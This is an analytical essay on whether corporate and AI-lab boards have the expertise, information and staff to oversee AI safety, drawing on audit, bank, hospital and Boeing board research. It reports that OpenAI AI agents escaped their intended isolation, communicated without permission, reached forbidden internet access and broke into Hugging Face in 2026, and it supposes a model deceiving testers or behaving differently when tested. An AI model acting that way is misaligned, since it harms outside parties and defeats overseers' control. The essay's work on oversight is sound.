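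Experience of supervising financial work, often as a chief executive, was the expertise that mattered in this study. Accounting and finance backgrounds had no significant effect on irregularities, even on committees with high standing. This supports the SEC's wider definition, while the share price evidence supports the narrower one. The findings may conflict because the researchers measured different things. An accountant may be better at spotting an unusual reserve, and a former chief executive may be better at challenging the current chief executive.

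In two cases, outside auditors had the relevant knowledge but still had the same trouble. Badolato and colleagues report that Arthur Andersen found many errors in the accounts of Waste Management, a rubbish collector, but could not persuade the company to correct them. In the other case, a court found that Ernst & Young's audits had uncovered virtually all of a client's violations, and blamed the audits' failure on the auditors' spinelessness in dealing with the client.

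A chief executive who wants an audit committee that won't challenge management may also be able to get one. Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues (2023), in *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*, found that companies with powerful chief executives were less likely to appoint accounting experts to the committee. Section 407 gives companies a reason to appoint someone who meets the definition of a financial expert, but under the wide definition a powerful chief executive can choose from many people who aren't accountants.

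### Bankers who bring their banks along

The SEC expected bankers to ask hard questions about the accounts. But a banker on the board also gives advice about borrowing and takeovers, and banks sell services for both.

*Financial Expertise of Directors* (Güner, Malmendier and Tate, 2007) followed 282 large American companies outside finance from 1988 to 2001. When a commercial banker joined the board, the company relied less on its own cash to pay for investment. A typical company invested an extra 36 cents for each extra dollar its business generated, compared with about 24 cents when a commercial banker was on the board. Loans to companies with a commercial banker on the board were about $347 million larger than loans to similar companies without one.

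Most of the extra lending went to companies that could already raise money easily, rather than to companies with promising projects they could not fund, where it would have been good for stockholders. Among companies that could raise money easily, loans involving a director's own bank were about $900 million larger than loans to companies with no banker on the board. Among companies that were short of money, the difference was only about $200 million. The companies that borrowed from their directors' banks had worse investment prospects than their industries, and their return on assets fell by 1.7 percentage points between the year before the loan and the year after. A large loan to a safe borrower is good business for the bank, even if the borrower has nothing very useful to spend it on.

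A company might appoint a banker to its board because it already plans to borrow. To account for this, Güner and colleagues used the troubles of American banks in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which made bankers less attractive as directors. Companies that happened to fill many seats in those years had fewer bankers on their boards later, for reasons that had little to do with their borrowing plans in the 1990s. The link between bankers and investment held up in this test, but with less certainty.

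Investment bankers, who earn fees from arranging takeovers, seemed to do harm when companies made acquisitions. In the five days around a takeover bid, bidders with an investment banker on the board lost an average of 1.3 percent of their value, compared with 0.3 percent for other bidders. For a company worth $20 billion, that difference is $200 million. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about loans, because the simple comparison falls just short of statistical significance and Güner and colleagues had no event like the banking crisis to test it against.

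Later researchers asked whether the trouble lay in the bankers' skills or in their conflicts of interest. They examined nearly 2,500 acquisitions announced between 1999 and 2008 and looked only at investment bankers without a conflict, according to Carrier Management (2014). Companies with such directors did better on their acquisitions by 0.8 percent of company value, or about $36 million. The two studies cover different companies and partly different years, but together they suggest that investment bankers have useful knowledge of takeovers and that stockholders benefit from it only if the banker has no conflict of interest. An executive of an AI company's main computing supplier would bring a similar mix of expertise and conflicting interests to the AI company's board.

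### What experts did at banks before 2008

After the financial crisis, many reformers blamed bank directors who had not understood what their banks were buying. JPMorgan Chase had 12 independent directors at the start of the crisis, and only two were financial experts by the definition in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010). About a quarter of the American banks in that study had no independent director with financial expertise.

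*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis. They performed slightly better while times were good and much worse once the crisis came, which suggests that ignorance was not the main problem. An earlier draft from 2010 found that the pattern was strongest at large banks, where more expertise also went with thinner cushions of capital, the stockholders' money that absorbs losses first.

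Minton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have understood the risks. Suppose a bank has $100 to invest, $5 from stockholders and $95 from depositors insured by the government. It can make a bet with an even chance of gaining or losing $20. If the bet wins, the stockholders keep the $20. If it loses, they lose their $5 and the government covers the other $15. On average, the bet gains society nothing but earns the stockholders $7.50. A director who understands this, and whose job is to serve the stockholders, has a reason to approve the bet.

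The study cannot prove that the experts caused the risk-taking, because banks that already favored risk may have recruited more people from finance. It also does not show that the same banks would have done better without them. The published version rules out one explanation, that powerful chief executives had picked experts to rubber-stamp their plans. The draft also found that banks with a higher share of independent directors, whether or not they were experts, tended to take less risk.

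German cooperative banks provide a partial check, because they belong to their members and have no outside stockholders pressing for higher returns. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 of them between 2004 and 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards also took more risk, and they performed no better. The researchers suspect overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on those boards. If they are right, a board can take too much risk even without that pressure from stockholders.

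### Boards without expertise

The strongest evidence that a lack of financial expertise on boards leads to losses comes from Germany's Landesbanken, regional banks that state governments and local savings banks have largely owned. Politicians have often sat on their supervisory boards. In the financial crisis, the Landesbanken held 21 percent of the German banking market's assets but took 43 percent of its write-downs, according to a summary of the research on VoxEU.

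Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, examined the biographies of 593 supervisory board members at the 29 largest German banks. Members at state-owned banks had much less financial and management experience than members at private ones. Banks whose boards had less financial competence lost more money.

With only 29 banks, it is hard to separate the effect of the boards from other differences between the state-owned banks and the rest. The Landesbanken had few ordinary savers as customers and may have had more reason to buy the foreign securities that collapsed. But the result doesn't seem to be limited to Germany. Hau, Radach and Thum report in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (2024) that researchers have since confirmed the link between competent supervision and bank performance in many countries.

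The German and American findings seem to contradict each other, though some of the difference may come from measurement. Minton and colleagues counted directors with jobs in finance, but they mention another study of American banks in the crisis that counted directors' years of banking experience and reached very different results. Another possible explanation is that German politicians approved purchases of American mortgage securities without understanding them, while American financiers understood similar purchases and judged them good bets for the stockholders. No researcher has tested that explanation directly, but it fits both sets of results.

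Hau and Thum's findings are evidence against letting politicians fill a board's seats, at least when the politicians appoint one another. A law could require public appointees to know the subject, but Hau and colleagues found in 2024 that German bank boards had become only slightly more competent despite legislation meant to raise standards, and that public banks still lagged behind. They want bank supervisors to measure each board's competence regularly and publish the results, which would at least let outsiders see whether a legal requirement had changed anything.

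### Why experts did better with accounts than with takeovers

An audit committee has the unusually clear job of checking whether the company's accounts follow accounting principles written by outsiders and used by other companies. A director who thinks a reserve is too small can point to the principle and to what similar companies set aside. No such rules exist for deciding whether to buy a competitor or build a factory, so a knowledgeable director who objects can offer only an opinion. This may be why Güner and colleagues found so little effect, good or bad, from financial experts who had no bank's interests to serve, since their companies had no particular question that only they could answer.

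An outside auditor also examines the accounts every year, and regulators and investors read them. Of the 159 restatements in Agrawal and Chadha's study, regulators started 25 and auditors started 15. The other 119 came from the companies themselves or from sources the study could not identify. An audit committee can therefore expect a serious error to be found eventually, even if its own members miss it.

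According to *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, outside directors of companies that had overstated their earnings later lost about a quarter of their seats on other boards, and audit committee members lost more. Directors who know this have a reason to read the accounts carefully, even if managers would prefer they didn't.

It is hard to say how much accounting principles and outside auditors contributed to the experts' usefulness, because every company in these studies had both. Without them, experts might be just as useful or lose most of their usefulness. The evidence on standing and loyalty is more direct, because companies differ in how much standing their audit committees have with managers and in whether the bankers on their boards have a bank's interests to serve.

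The SEC could also be flexible about which industry an expert came from, because the same general accounting principles apply across industries. Someone who has audited a chain of shops can learn how an insurer sets its reserves. The SEC dropped the requirement that an expert have experience with estimates like the company's own, partly because the few people who had it might work for competitors. AI safety still largely lacks such shared principles, so experience in a different industry would transfer less well, and a board might have to choose between people who know the subject and people who have no ties to a rival.

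## What expertise a safety board needs

An audit committee can rely on shared accounting principles and an annual outside audit, but a director judging whether an AI model is safe to release has much less to go on. Suppose testers ask a model 100 times for help with making a biological weapon, and it refuses every time. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent, which would mean about 300 successes in 10,000 attempts. The result also depends on whether the testers asked as skillfully as a real attacker would.

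A director who has run such tests would know to raise both points. But if managers reply that nobody will try 10,000 times, she has no rule to cite, because the field has no accepted standard for how many failures are too many. The company also usually designs the tests and decides which outsiders may repeat them. A safety board therefore needs experts more than an audit committee does, since nobody else is sure to catch what the board misses, but managers can also dismiss their objections more easily.

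### Hospital boards and the quality of care

Hospital boards also oversee work that can kill people. *Hospital governance and the quality of care* (Jha and Epstein, 2010) surveyed 722 chairs of American hospital boards. Fewer than half put quality of care among their board's top two priorities, from a list that also included finances and business strategy. Only 44 percent counted it among the two main criteria for judging the chief executive's performance, according to O'Reilly (2009), and few chairs reported any special training in the subject.

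Hospitals whose boards gave priority to quality scored better on national measures of care, according to a survey reported by HealthLeaders Media. The survey can't show that the boards caused the difference, because directors may take more interest in quality at a hospital that already provides good care. *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance* (Tsai, Jha and colleagues, 2015) found a similar link in the United States and England, but its direction is uncertain there too.

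Jha and others also asked English chairs the same questions, and 132 of 171 replied. The English chairs knew more about quality than the Americans and spent more of their time on it, but the link between a board's attention to quality and its hospital's results was generally weaker in England. Chairs in both countries greatly overestimated how good their hospitals were. Directors of AI companies are probably at least as prone to this mistake, because they have few figures comparable to the published scores that hospital chairs can look up.

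English hospital boards must include a doctor and a nurse among their executive members, which gives specialists a vote. *Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards* describes strong leadership by nurses at four of six hospitals. One chief nurse saw her role as "pricking the conscience of the board continuously". Chief nurses had become more prominent after an inquiry into terrible care at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, led boards to give quality of care a higher priority. Nurses presumably knew as much before the inquiry, but their boards had spent less time on quality.

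American hospitals with a board committee devoted solely to quality have tended to give better care and have lower death rates, especially when the chief medical officer sits on the committee. An AI company could likewise put its head of safety on the board's safety committee. She would know far more about the company's models than the outside directors, but she would also depend on the chief executive for her job.

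Outside checks can make directors complacent, too. *Hospital board oversight of quality and safety* reports concern, after the care failures at Mid Staffordshire, that boards had relied on external audits and given too little attention to wider questions about patients' care. If governments start to inspect AI models, boards will need to continue their own oversight after a model passes.

### Should the law require an expert?

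After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve to make large banks set up risk committees. The Federal Reserve's rule now applies to American bank groups with at least $50 billion in assets. An independent director must chair the committee, and at least one member must have experience identifying, assessing and managing risks at large, complex financial firms.

The rule doesn't specify which risks that member should know about. Someone who spent 20 years judging whether borrowers would repay could qualify, even if the bank's main risk was something else. Silicon Valley Bank, which was large enough for the rule to apply, failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that the board had not received adequate information about the bank's risks and had not held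 managers accountable. One failure is weak evidence against a rule that covers dozens of banks, but it shows that a qualified committee can do little with poor information.

The SEC considered a similar approach to cybersecurity. In March 2022 it proposed that listed companies disclose whether any director had expertise in the subject, which could come from work experience, a degree or certificate, or other relevant knowledge. It dropped the idea in July 2023, reasoning that managers run a company's defences and that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy often oversee them well without being specialists. Companies must still describe how the board oversees the risk and what expertise the responsible managers have.

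The SEC's reasoning is the best official argument for generalists on a safety board, but it only partly applies to AI companies. A company that suffers a breach loses money and customers, so its managers mostly want what the board wants. An AI company may profit from releasing a model whose dangers fall on other people, which would give managers a reason to play down those dangers to directors who rely on their expertise.

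### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed minutes after take-off and killed 157. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

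Boeing stockholders obtained internal board records and sued the directors. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let their main claim go ahead. At that stage a judge generally accepts the stockholders' allegations as true, so her account is not a finding after a trial. By her account, the board had no committee responsible for aeroplane safety and set aside no regular time to discuss it. The audit committee dealt with risk mainly as a financial matter, and the board had no procedure for ensuring that employees' safety warnings reached it.

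Boeing's directors held their first call about the Lion Air crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 they decided to put off any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished. A second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed the next month.

Boeing's board had members with relevant experience. Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral, had served on nuclear submarines, and Lynn Good ran an electricity company with nuclear power stations. Both came from fields where people take accidents very seriously, but the board had given nobody the job of asking about safety.

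After the second crash the board set up an Aerospace Safety Committee, with Giambastiani as chair. The directors then settled the lawsuit without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to:

- appoint another director with experience in aviation or aerospace, engineering or product safety oversight within a year;
- keep at least three directors with such experience;
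- report publicly on safety every year;
- appoint an ombudsperson to hear concerns from employees who did certification work on the regulator's behalf.

By the start of 2024 Boeing's directors included David Joyce, who had run General Electric's jet-engine business, and Stayce Harris, a retired Air Force general and former airline pilot. On 5 January a panel covering an unused doorway blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at a Boeing factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts needed to hold it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

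The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) capped 737 MAX production at 38 planes a month until October 2025, when it raised the limit to 42. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the 737 MAX crashes reported that Boeing's senior managers and other staff had very different views of safety culture. The chief executive left later that year.

Boeing's new directors did not prevent the accident, but they may have prevented others, and directors cannot inspect every plane. The settlement also defined safety expertise loosely. Aviation experience alone was enough, so an aerospace executive who had spent a whole career in sales could have counted as a safety appointment.

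### What do the AI boards know?

Researchers who study AI ethics boards, which advise a company's directors or check their decisions, expect most of these boards to need technical, ethical and legal knowledge. They also advise companies to consider a candidate's seniority and reputation. Executives are more likely to listen to senior people, although junior people often do the work. A celebrity may mainly provide publicity, and a controversial member can cause the board to fail. In 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council and shut it down about a week later, after protests over two of its members.

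The same researchers favour letting members choose their own successors, because a company that made the appointments could gradually change the board's direction. They would let a board remove a member only by a special majority and for a serious reason, such as breaking its code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. Anthropic's trustees have much less protection, because they face re-election by one another every year.

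A board that oversees dangerous AI also needs people who understand security and safety engineering. Security matters because someone might steal a model, and safety engineering is the practice of designing systems so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster. Financial knowledge also helps. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Directors who know the company can afford a delay will find it easier to insist on one.

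The table below maps these skills. It covers OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on the assumption that the four members OpenAI named in 2024 still serve alongside Paul Christiano. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. For Anthropic, the table covers the four directors who are not executives, since any independent committee members would have to come from that group.

| Skill | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's outside directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
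|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Kolter, Christiano | Little; Hastings studied computer science | None |
| Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | Christiano | None | None |
| Security | Nakasone, Kolter | None | Fontaine and Stubbs, in defence and national security |
| Safety engineering | None | Narasimhan, in medicines | None |
| Law | Seligman | None | None since Cuéllar left |
| Finance | Some, from running businesses | Liddell, Razavi | Bernanke |
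| Crisis management | Nakasone | Liddell | Bernanke |

OpenAI's committee has the most technical knowledge. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has published methods for defeating AI models' safeguards. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The OpenAI Foundation noted when it appointed him that he later evaluated advanced models for the US government. Paul Nakasone ran the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, and Nicole Seligman was Sony's top lawyer.

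The committee most clearly lacks expertise in safety engineering. Someone who had worked on nuclear reactors might ask what stops an accident after the first safeguard fails, which is a useful question at a company whose AI agents got out of their intended isolation in July.

Anthropic's outside directors have different strengths. Chris Liddell was finance chief at Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, according to CMOtech. Vas Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and Anthropic cited his experience in a heavily regulated industry as a main reason for appointing him. He is used to having to show that a product is safe before it goes on sale. But drug regulators specify what counts as evidence of safety, and nobody has yet done that for AI.

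None of the four has worked on AI safety, so the directors who know the most about it are Dario and Daniela Amodei, the executives the others are supposed to oversee. If Dario Amodei told the board that a worrying test result was a fluke, the outside directors would need someone else to tell them whether he was right.

### Is the trust a governance body or a safety body?

The table supports Mowshowitz's criticism that the trust does not look like an AI safety body. Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees for their expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise, according to a report quoted by AI Lab Watch. Two of them, Christiano and Jason Matheny, knew AI safety well. Both have left the trust, and Christiano now helps oversee a competitor.

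The case for generalists on the present trust is that its main job is choosing directors, which requires judging people and noticing when an institution is going wrong. Ben Bernanke led the Federal Reserve when banks full of specialists lost enormous sums, so he has seen how confident experts can all be wrong at once. Richard Fontaine has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and can judge how governments might misuse a model. Kahn reports that Christopher Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. Stubbs has also written about making AI-assisted research reproducible.

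AI safety is also a small field, and many of its specialists have read the same papers and worked with the same people. As the earlier calculation showed, a board gains little from adding members who share the same judgement. A trust of five alignment researchers could miss an economic or political danger that Bernanke or Fontaine would see at once.

The trust's job is no longer limited to choosing people. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But according to Sharma, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to risks that other companies' AI already poses.

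Suppose a competitor has released a model that helps amateurs break into computer networks, and Anthropic's new model seems slightly better at it. Managers argue that attackers will use the competitor's model anyway. Bernanke could point out that if every company reasons this way, each release justifies the next and the danger keeps growing. But someone would also have to check whether the new model is only slightly better. Perhaps the testers gave it an hour for each task, and it would pull far ahead given a day. Somebody who has run such tests is much more likely to ask about that.

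The trust could hire advisers to check, but it would still have to decide which of them to believe, and trustees who know nothing about the subject might choose the most senior or the most reassuring. Badolato and colleagues' work on audit committees suggests a similar danger, since high standing seemed to help only when most members also had financial expertise.

The charge therefore seems fair, but it does not mean that Anthropic should replace its generalists. Filling the two seats that were empty in October, one on the trust and one on the company's board, with AI safety specialists would close most of the gap.

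### A draft definition of an AI safety expert

A company could satisfy a vague requirement for safety expertise by relabelling someone it already had, as many companies probably did when they first had to name financial experts. A stricter definition could follow the SEC's five-part model. An AI safety expert would be a director who has:

1. an understanding of how companies train large AI models and of the main ways such models could cause severe harm;
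2. the ability to assess whether test results support a conclusion that a model is safe enough to release;
3. experience, within the past five years, of designing, running or reviewing tests of advanced models' dangerous capabilities or safeguards, or of actively supervising people who do;
4. an understanding of the security measures and other controls that limit the harm if a model misbehaves or someone steals it;
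5. an understanding of what a board's safety committee does.

A director could gain this knowledge at an AI developer, a university, a testing organisation or a government body that evaluates models. As under the SEC's rule, other relevant experience would count if the company described it. The SEC's rule has no equivalent of the five-year limit. Accounting principles change slowly, but someone who last tested a language model in 2019 would be out of date.

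| Person | Meets the definition? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Yes | He has evaluated advanced models for the US government |
| Zico Kolter | Yes | His research tests whether attackers can defeat models' safeguards |
| Dario Amodei | Yes | He is a former AI researcher who supervises this work, but he is not independent |
| Sam Altman | Arguable | He decides on releases, which may not amount to actively supervising tests |
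| Paul Nakasone | Probably not | He is strong on security, but his career was not in testing AI models |
| Vas Narasimhan | No | He has overseen trials of medicines, not of AI models |
| Christopher Stubbs | No | He can weigh scientific evidence and uses AI daily, but he is not an evaluator of models |
| Ben Bernanke | No | His expertise is in economics and financial crises |

The definition separates these people fairly well. OpenAI's committee has two experts and the trust has none. On Anthropic's board, only the two executives have a good claim to qualify. Altman is hard to classify, because if receiving staff recommendations counted as active supervision, almost any AI company's chief executive would be a safety expert. A safety definition should require experts to have taken a real part in safety work, as the SEC's rule does for finance.

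The third part excludes the most people. Without it, Nakasone and perhaps Stubbs might qualify, and companies would find it much easier to recruit. The SEC loosened its draft for much the same reason. That carried less risk in accounting, where outside auditors can make up for a weak expert. Until AI has a similar outside check, keeping the third part seems worth the added difficulty in recruiting.

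A company might also ask to count Nakasone and Stubbs together as one expert, combining his knowledge of security with Stubbs's knowledge of evidence. The SEC refused such combinations for financial experts, and a safety board should refuse them too, since neither man would bring experience of testing models. Nakasone would still be very valuable on the committee. The definition sets a minimum for one or two seats and would be a bad test for all of them.

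A safety board would be much better off with two specialists than with one. Four generalists can hardly dispute a lone specialist's claim that a model is safe, but if two specialists disagree in front of them, they can at least ask each one what evidence would change their mind.

### Experts who have ties to the companies

The definition deliberately leaves out independence, because Dario Amodei has expertise even though he can't oversee himself. A company should disclose a director's ties separately. However, most people who meet the definition learned their skills at an AI company or do work that depends on one.

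Christiano used to work for OpenAI, and the announcement of his appointment does not mention whether he still has a financial interest from that job. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI systems, so its customers could include AI developers. These ties don't show that either man would go easy on OpenAI, and Christiano's time there may help him know where to look for problems. But bankers on boards were useful mainly when they had no bank's interests to serve, and the same may be true of AI experts.

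Generalists can have ties to the AI industry as well. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that Stubbs had helped Harvard's largest faculty get access to AI models, including Anthropic's Claude. Less than three weeks after Harvard announced that he was leaving his post as an AI adviser, Anthropic announced that he had joined the trust. His successor at Harvard had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic. Another Harvard professor holds a technical post at OpenAI, and another does AI research for Google. Helping a university get access to Claude is a much weaker tie than owning shares, but the example shows that choosing trustees from universities doesn't ensure much distance from the industry.

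Conflicts can also empty seats, and loops presumes that one led Jay Kreps to resign from Anthropic's board.

Companies could require safety directors to sell any shares in AI developers, publicly disclose their consulting work and grants, and wait two years after leaving before taking a job with the company. The waiting period would have stopped Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from moving straight from the trust to an executive post. These rules would put off some good candidates, who might earn far more elsewhere, so companies may have to pay safety directors well in cash.

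Recusal, or stepping aside from a particular decision, is less drastic but can remove the expertise when the board most needs it. If Gray Swan had tested a new OpenAI model and Kolter stepped aside from the decision, Christiano would be the only expert among the committee's other four members. If he also had to step aside, the decision would fall to the remaining three, none of whom meets the definition of an expert.

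OpenAI's committee gained an experienced evaluator in Christiano, but because of his recusal the US government can no longer use him to evaluate any company's models.

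## Do boards have the information, time and staff to oversee AI safety?

Outside directors spend most of their working time elsewhere and learn about a company largely from the managers they oversee. Even an expert like Paul Christiano, who has the knowledge to challenge test results, can't do so if nobody shows them to him.

### What outsiders can learn

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, studied companies that new rules had forced to add outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and got worse where information was hard to get.

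A supermarket's director can visit the shops, compare prices with a competitor's and read financial analysts' reports. Nobody can learn by walking around an AI company's offices whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. The study measured company performance, so applying it to safety is a guess, but a poorly informed safety director could plausibly do harm by approving a dangerous model because its summary looked reassuring, or by holding up a safe one because a phrase in the summary alarmed her.

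Chief executives can also make information harder to get. Telling the board about a problem brings useful advice but also gives the board a reason to interfere, so economists who model boards expect managers to withhold more information when outsiders are in control. Suppose a chief executive hears that a model may have deceived its testers, and thinks there is a one in five chance that the finding is real. She might tell a friendly board at once, but wait until she is sure before telling a board she thinks would cancel the launch. A chief executive who fears an accident as much as the directors do has less reason to wait, but directors can't be certain that theirs feels this way.

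### Directors with other jobs

*Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2004) examined a large sample of American industrial companies. It found that companies where most outside directors sat on three or more boards had lower profits and were less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. Boards with a majority of independent but busy directors were no more likely to replace the chief executive in those cases than boards dominated by insiders. Investors also welcomed the departure of busy directors. One might have expected busy directors to look better, since good directors attract invitations from other boards.

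The study counted board seats, but a full-time job probably takes more of a director's time than a third board. At least four of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors run other companies: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Vas Narasimhan, an Anthropic director, runs Novartis, and two of the four trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust run other organisations.

Directors can put more of their time into oversight, but their other work can suffer. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, found that boards monitored better when most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. Those companies overpaid their chief executives less and manipulated their earnings less, but their directors gave weaker advice on strategy. An ordinary company might not accept weaker advice in return for better monitoring,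 but a safety committee should, because its job isn't to help managers plan the next product.

Even with more time, directors could not review everything themselves. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, a director would need about 194 hours to read them all, or nearly five working weeks. Directors will always depend on summaries from other people, and some of OpenAI's former directors did not trust the summaries they were getting.

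### What did OpenAI's directors know before November 2023?

Tasha McCauley was one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. In May 2026, she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the nonprofit structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. She said the directors' concerns included lies and resistance to oversight, and that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

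Shivon Zilis, another former director, gave the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released without first telling the board, according to California Insider. Zilis is Musk's companion, so she had a reason to help his case, but reporters had described the board's surprise over ChatGPT long before the trial.

Altman defended his honesty on the stand (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). California Insider quotes him as feeling bad about "the misunderstandings" and saying "that was never my intent".

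David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, was a paid expert for Musk. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. This seems right, because a board that objects only after an accident teaches managers that they can skip reviews when nothing goes wrong.

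The judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk had argued that OpenAI's leaders betrayed its founding purpose, so the dismissal does not settle how well they informed the directors. But whether Altman concealed things or merely forgot to mention them, the directors relied too heavily on him. Somebody working for the board inside the company would probably have told the directors about ChatGPT before its release.

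### The Safety and Security Committee's record

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a model's release, also reviews evidence before launches. OpenAI says that for its o1 model in 2024, the committee examined the safety evaluation results and the criteria for judging whether the model was fit to launch.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, told reporters in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays to model releases. He declined to say whether it ever had, because its proceedings were confidential (Fortune (2025)). Six months later, he testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more information before a final review had also ended up delaying models "many other times", and that the company had not pushed back.

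Kolter's testimony about the two formal requests is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers send it. Not For Private Gain, which published the testimony, calls it encouraging but points out that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. A formal request could mean a two-day delay to finish a test or a two-month delay over an unsolved danger. The public learned of the requests only because Kolter testified in a competitor's lawsuit.

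A late launch is not in itself evidence of an active committee, because staff may have prompted the delay. In September 2026 OpenAI put off a new model because of security concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

Kolter's testimony also suggests that the power to ask questions is useful. If a review can't finish until the company answers, a request for data can delay a launch without a formal order. A committee with its own analysts could ask more and better questions.

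As of September, however, Not For Private Gain could find no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff for overseeing the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March, mainly to give out grants and run its operations, and had no chief executive. The 2025 agreements with the attorneys general require the company to give the Foundation the people and resources it needs free of charge, but the contract that governs this help is not public. The SSC may be borrowing OpenAI's safety staff under that contract, in which case it would have skilled help from people who were judging their own managers.

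Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may only have meant that the Foundation does no research. The description is still strange, because a committee of the Foundation can stop a release.

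### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The overlap is useful because a Foundation director who attends the company's meetings hears about products, budgets and launch dates without having to ask. In the Danish research on managerial distance, companies did better with one or two shared directors than with none, but worse when they had many, as this company does.

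Critics worry about those directors' financial interests. Of the ten people on the Foundation's board before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Vélez's Nubank, Vince's BNY and D'Angelo's Quora are OpenAI customers. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres, and Altman has invested in some of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Under the 2025 agreements, the company's own board decides whether an outside tie compromises a director's independence.

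OpenAI and the attorneys general chose to manage the overlap instead of ending it. The SSC's chair may not sit on the company's board but may observe its meetings. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Altman gave up his seat on the SSC in 2024. OpenAI can fairly say that he is the only director who works for the company.

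The overlap extends to the SSC. In November 2025, all three of Kolter's colleagues on the committee also sat on the company's board. If they still serve, they make up three of the committee's five members, and Kolter and Christiano would then need one of their votes for a majority in favor of a delay.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident, and when?

Most of the dates below for the July break-in come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The 27 June and 7 July dates come from Not For Private Gain.

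| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who understood what |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent communicating without permission, and cases of forbidden internet access | The team knew of the activity |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to a security test and advised that they did not need to stop it | The staff who responded knew of a link to the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage | The leaders of the response did not know how significant the agents' communication was |
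| 7 July | Testing resumed | No change |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in | OpenAI had not connected it to its own models |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity | Security staff began to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked the activity to the break-in | The company understood what had happened |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The SSC was overseeing the review |

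About eight weeks passed between the first warning sign and the day OpenAI understood it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it escalated early signs poorly and should have responded faster to some of them.

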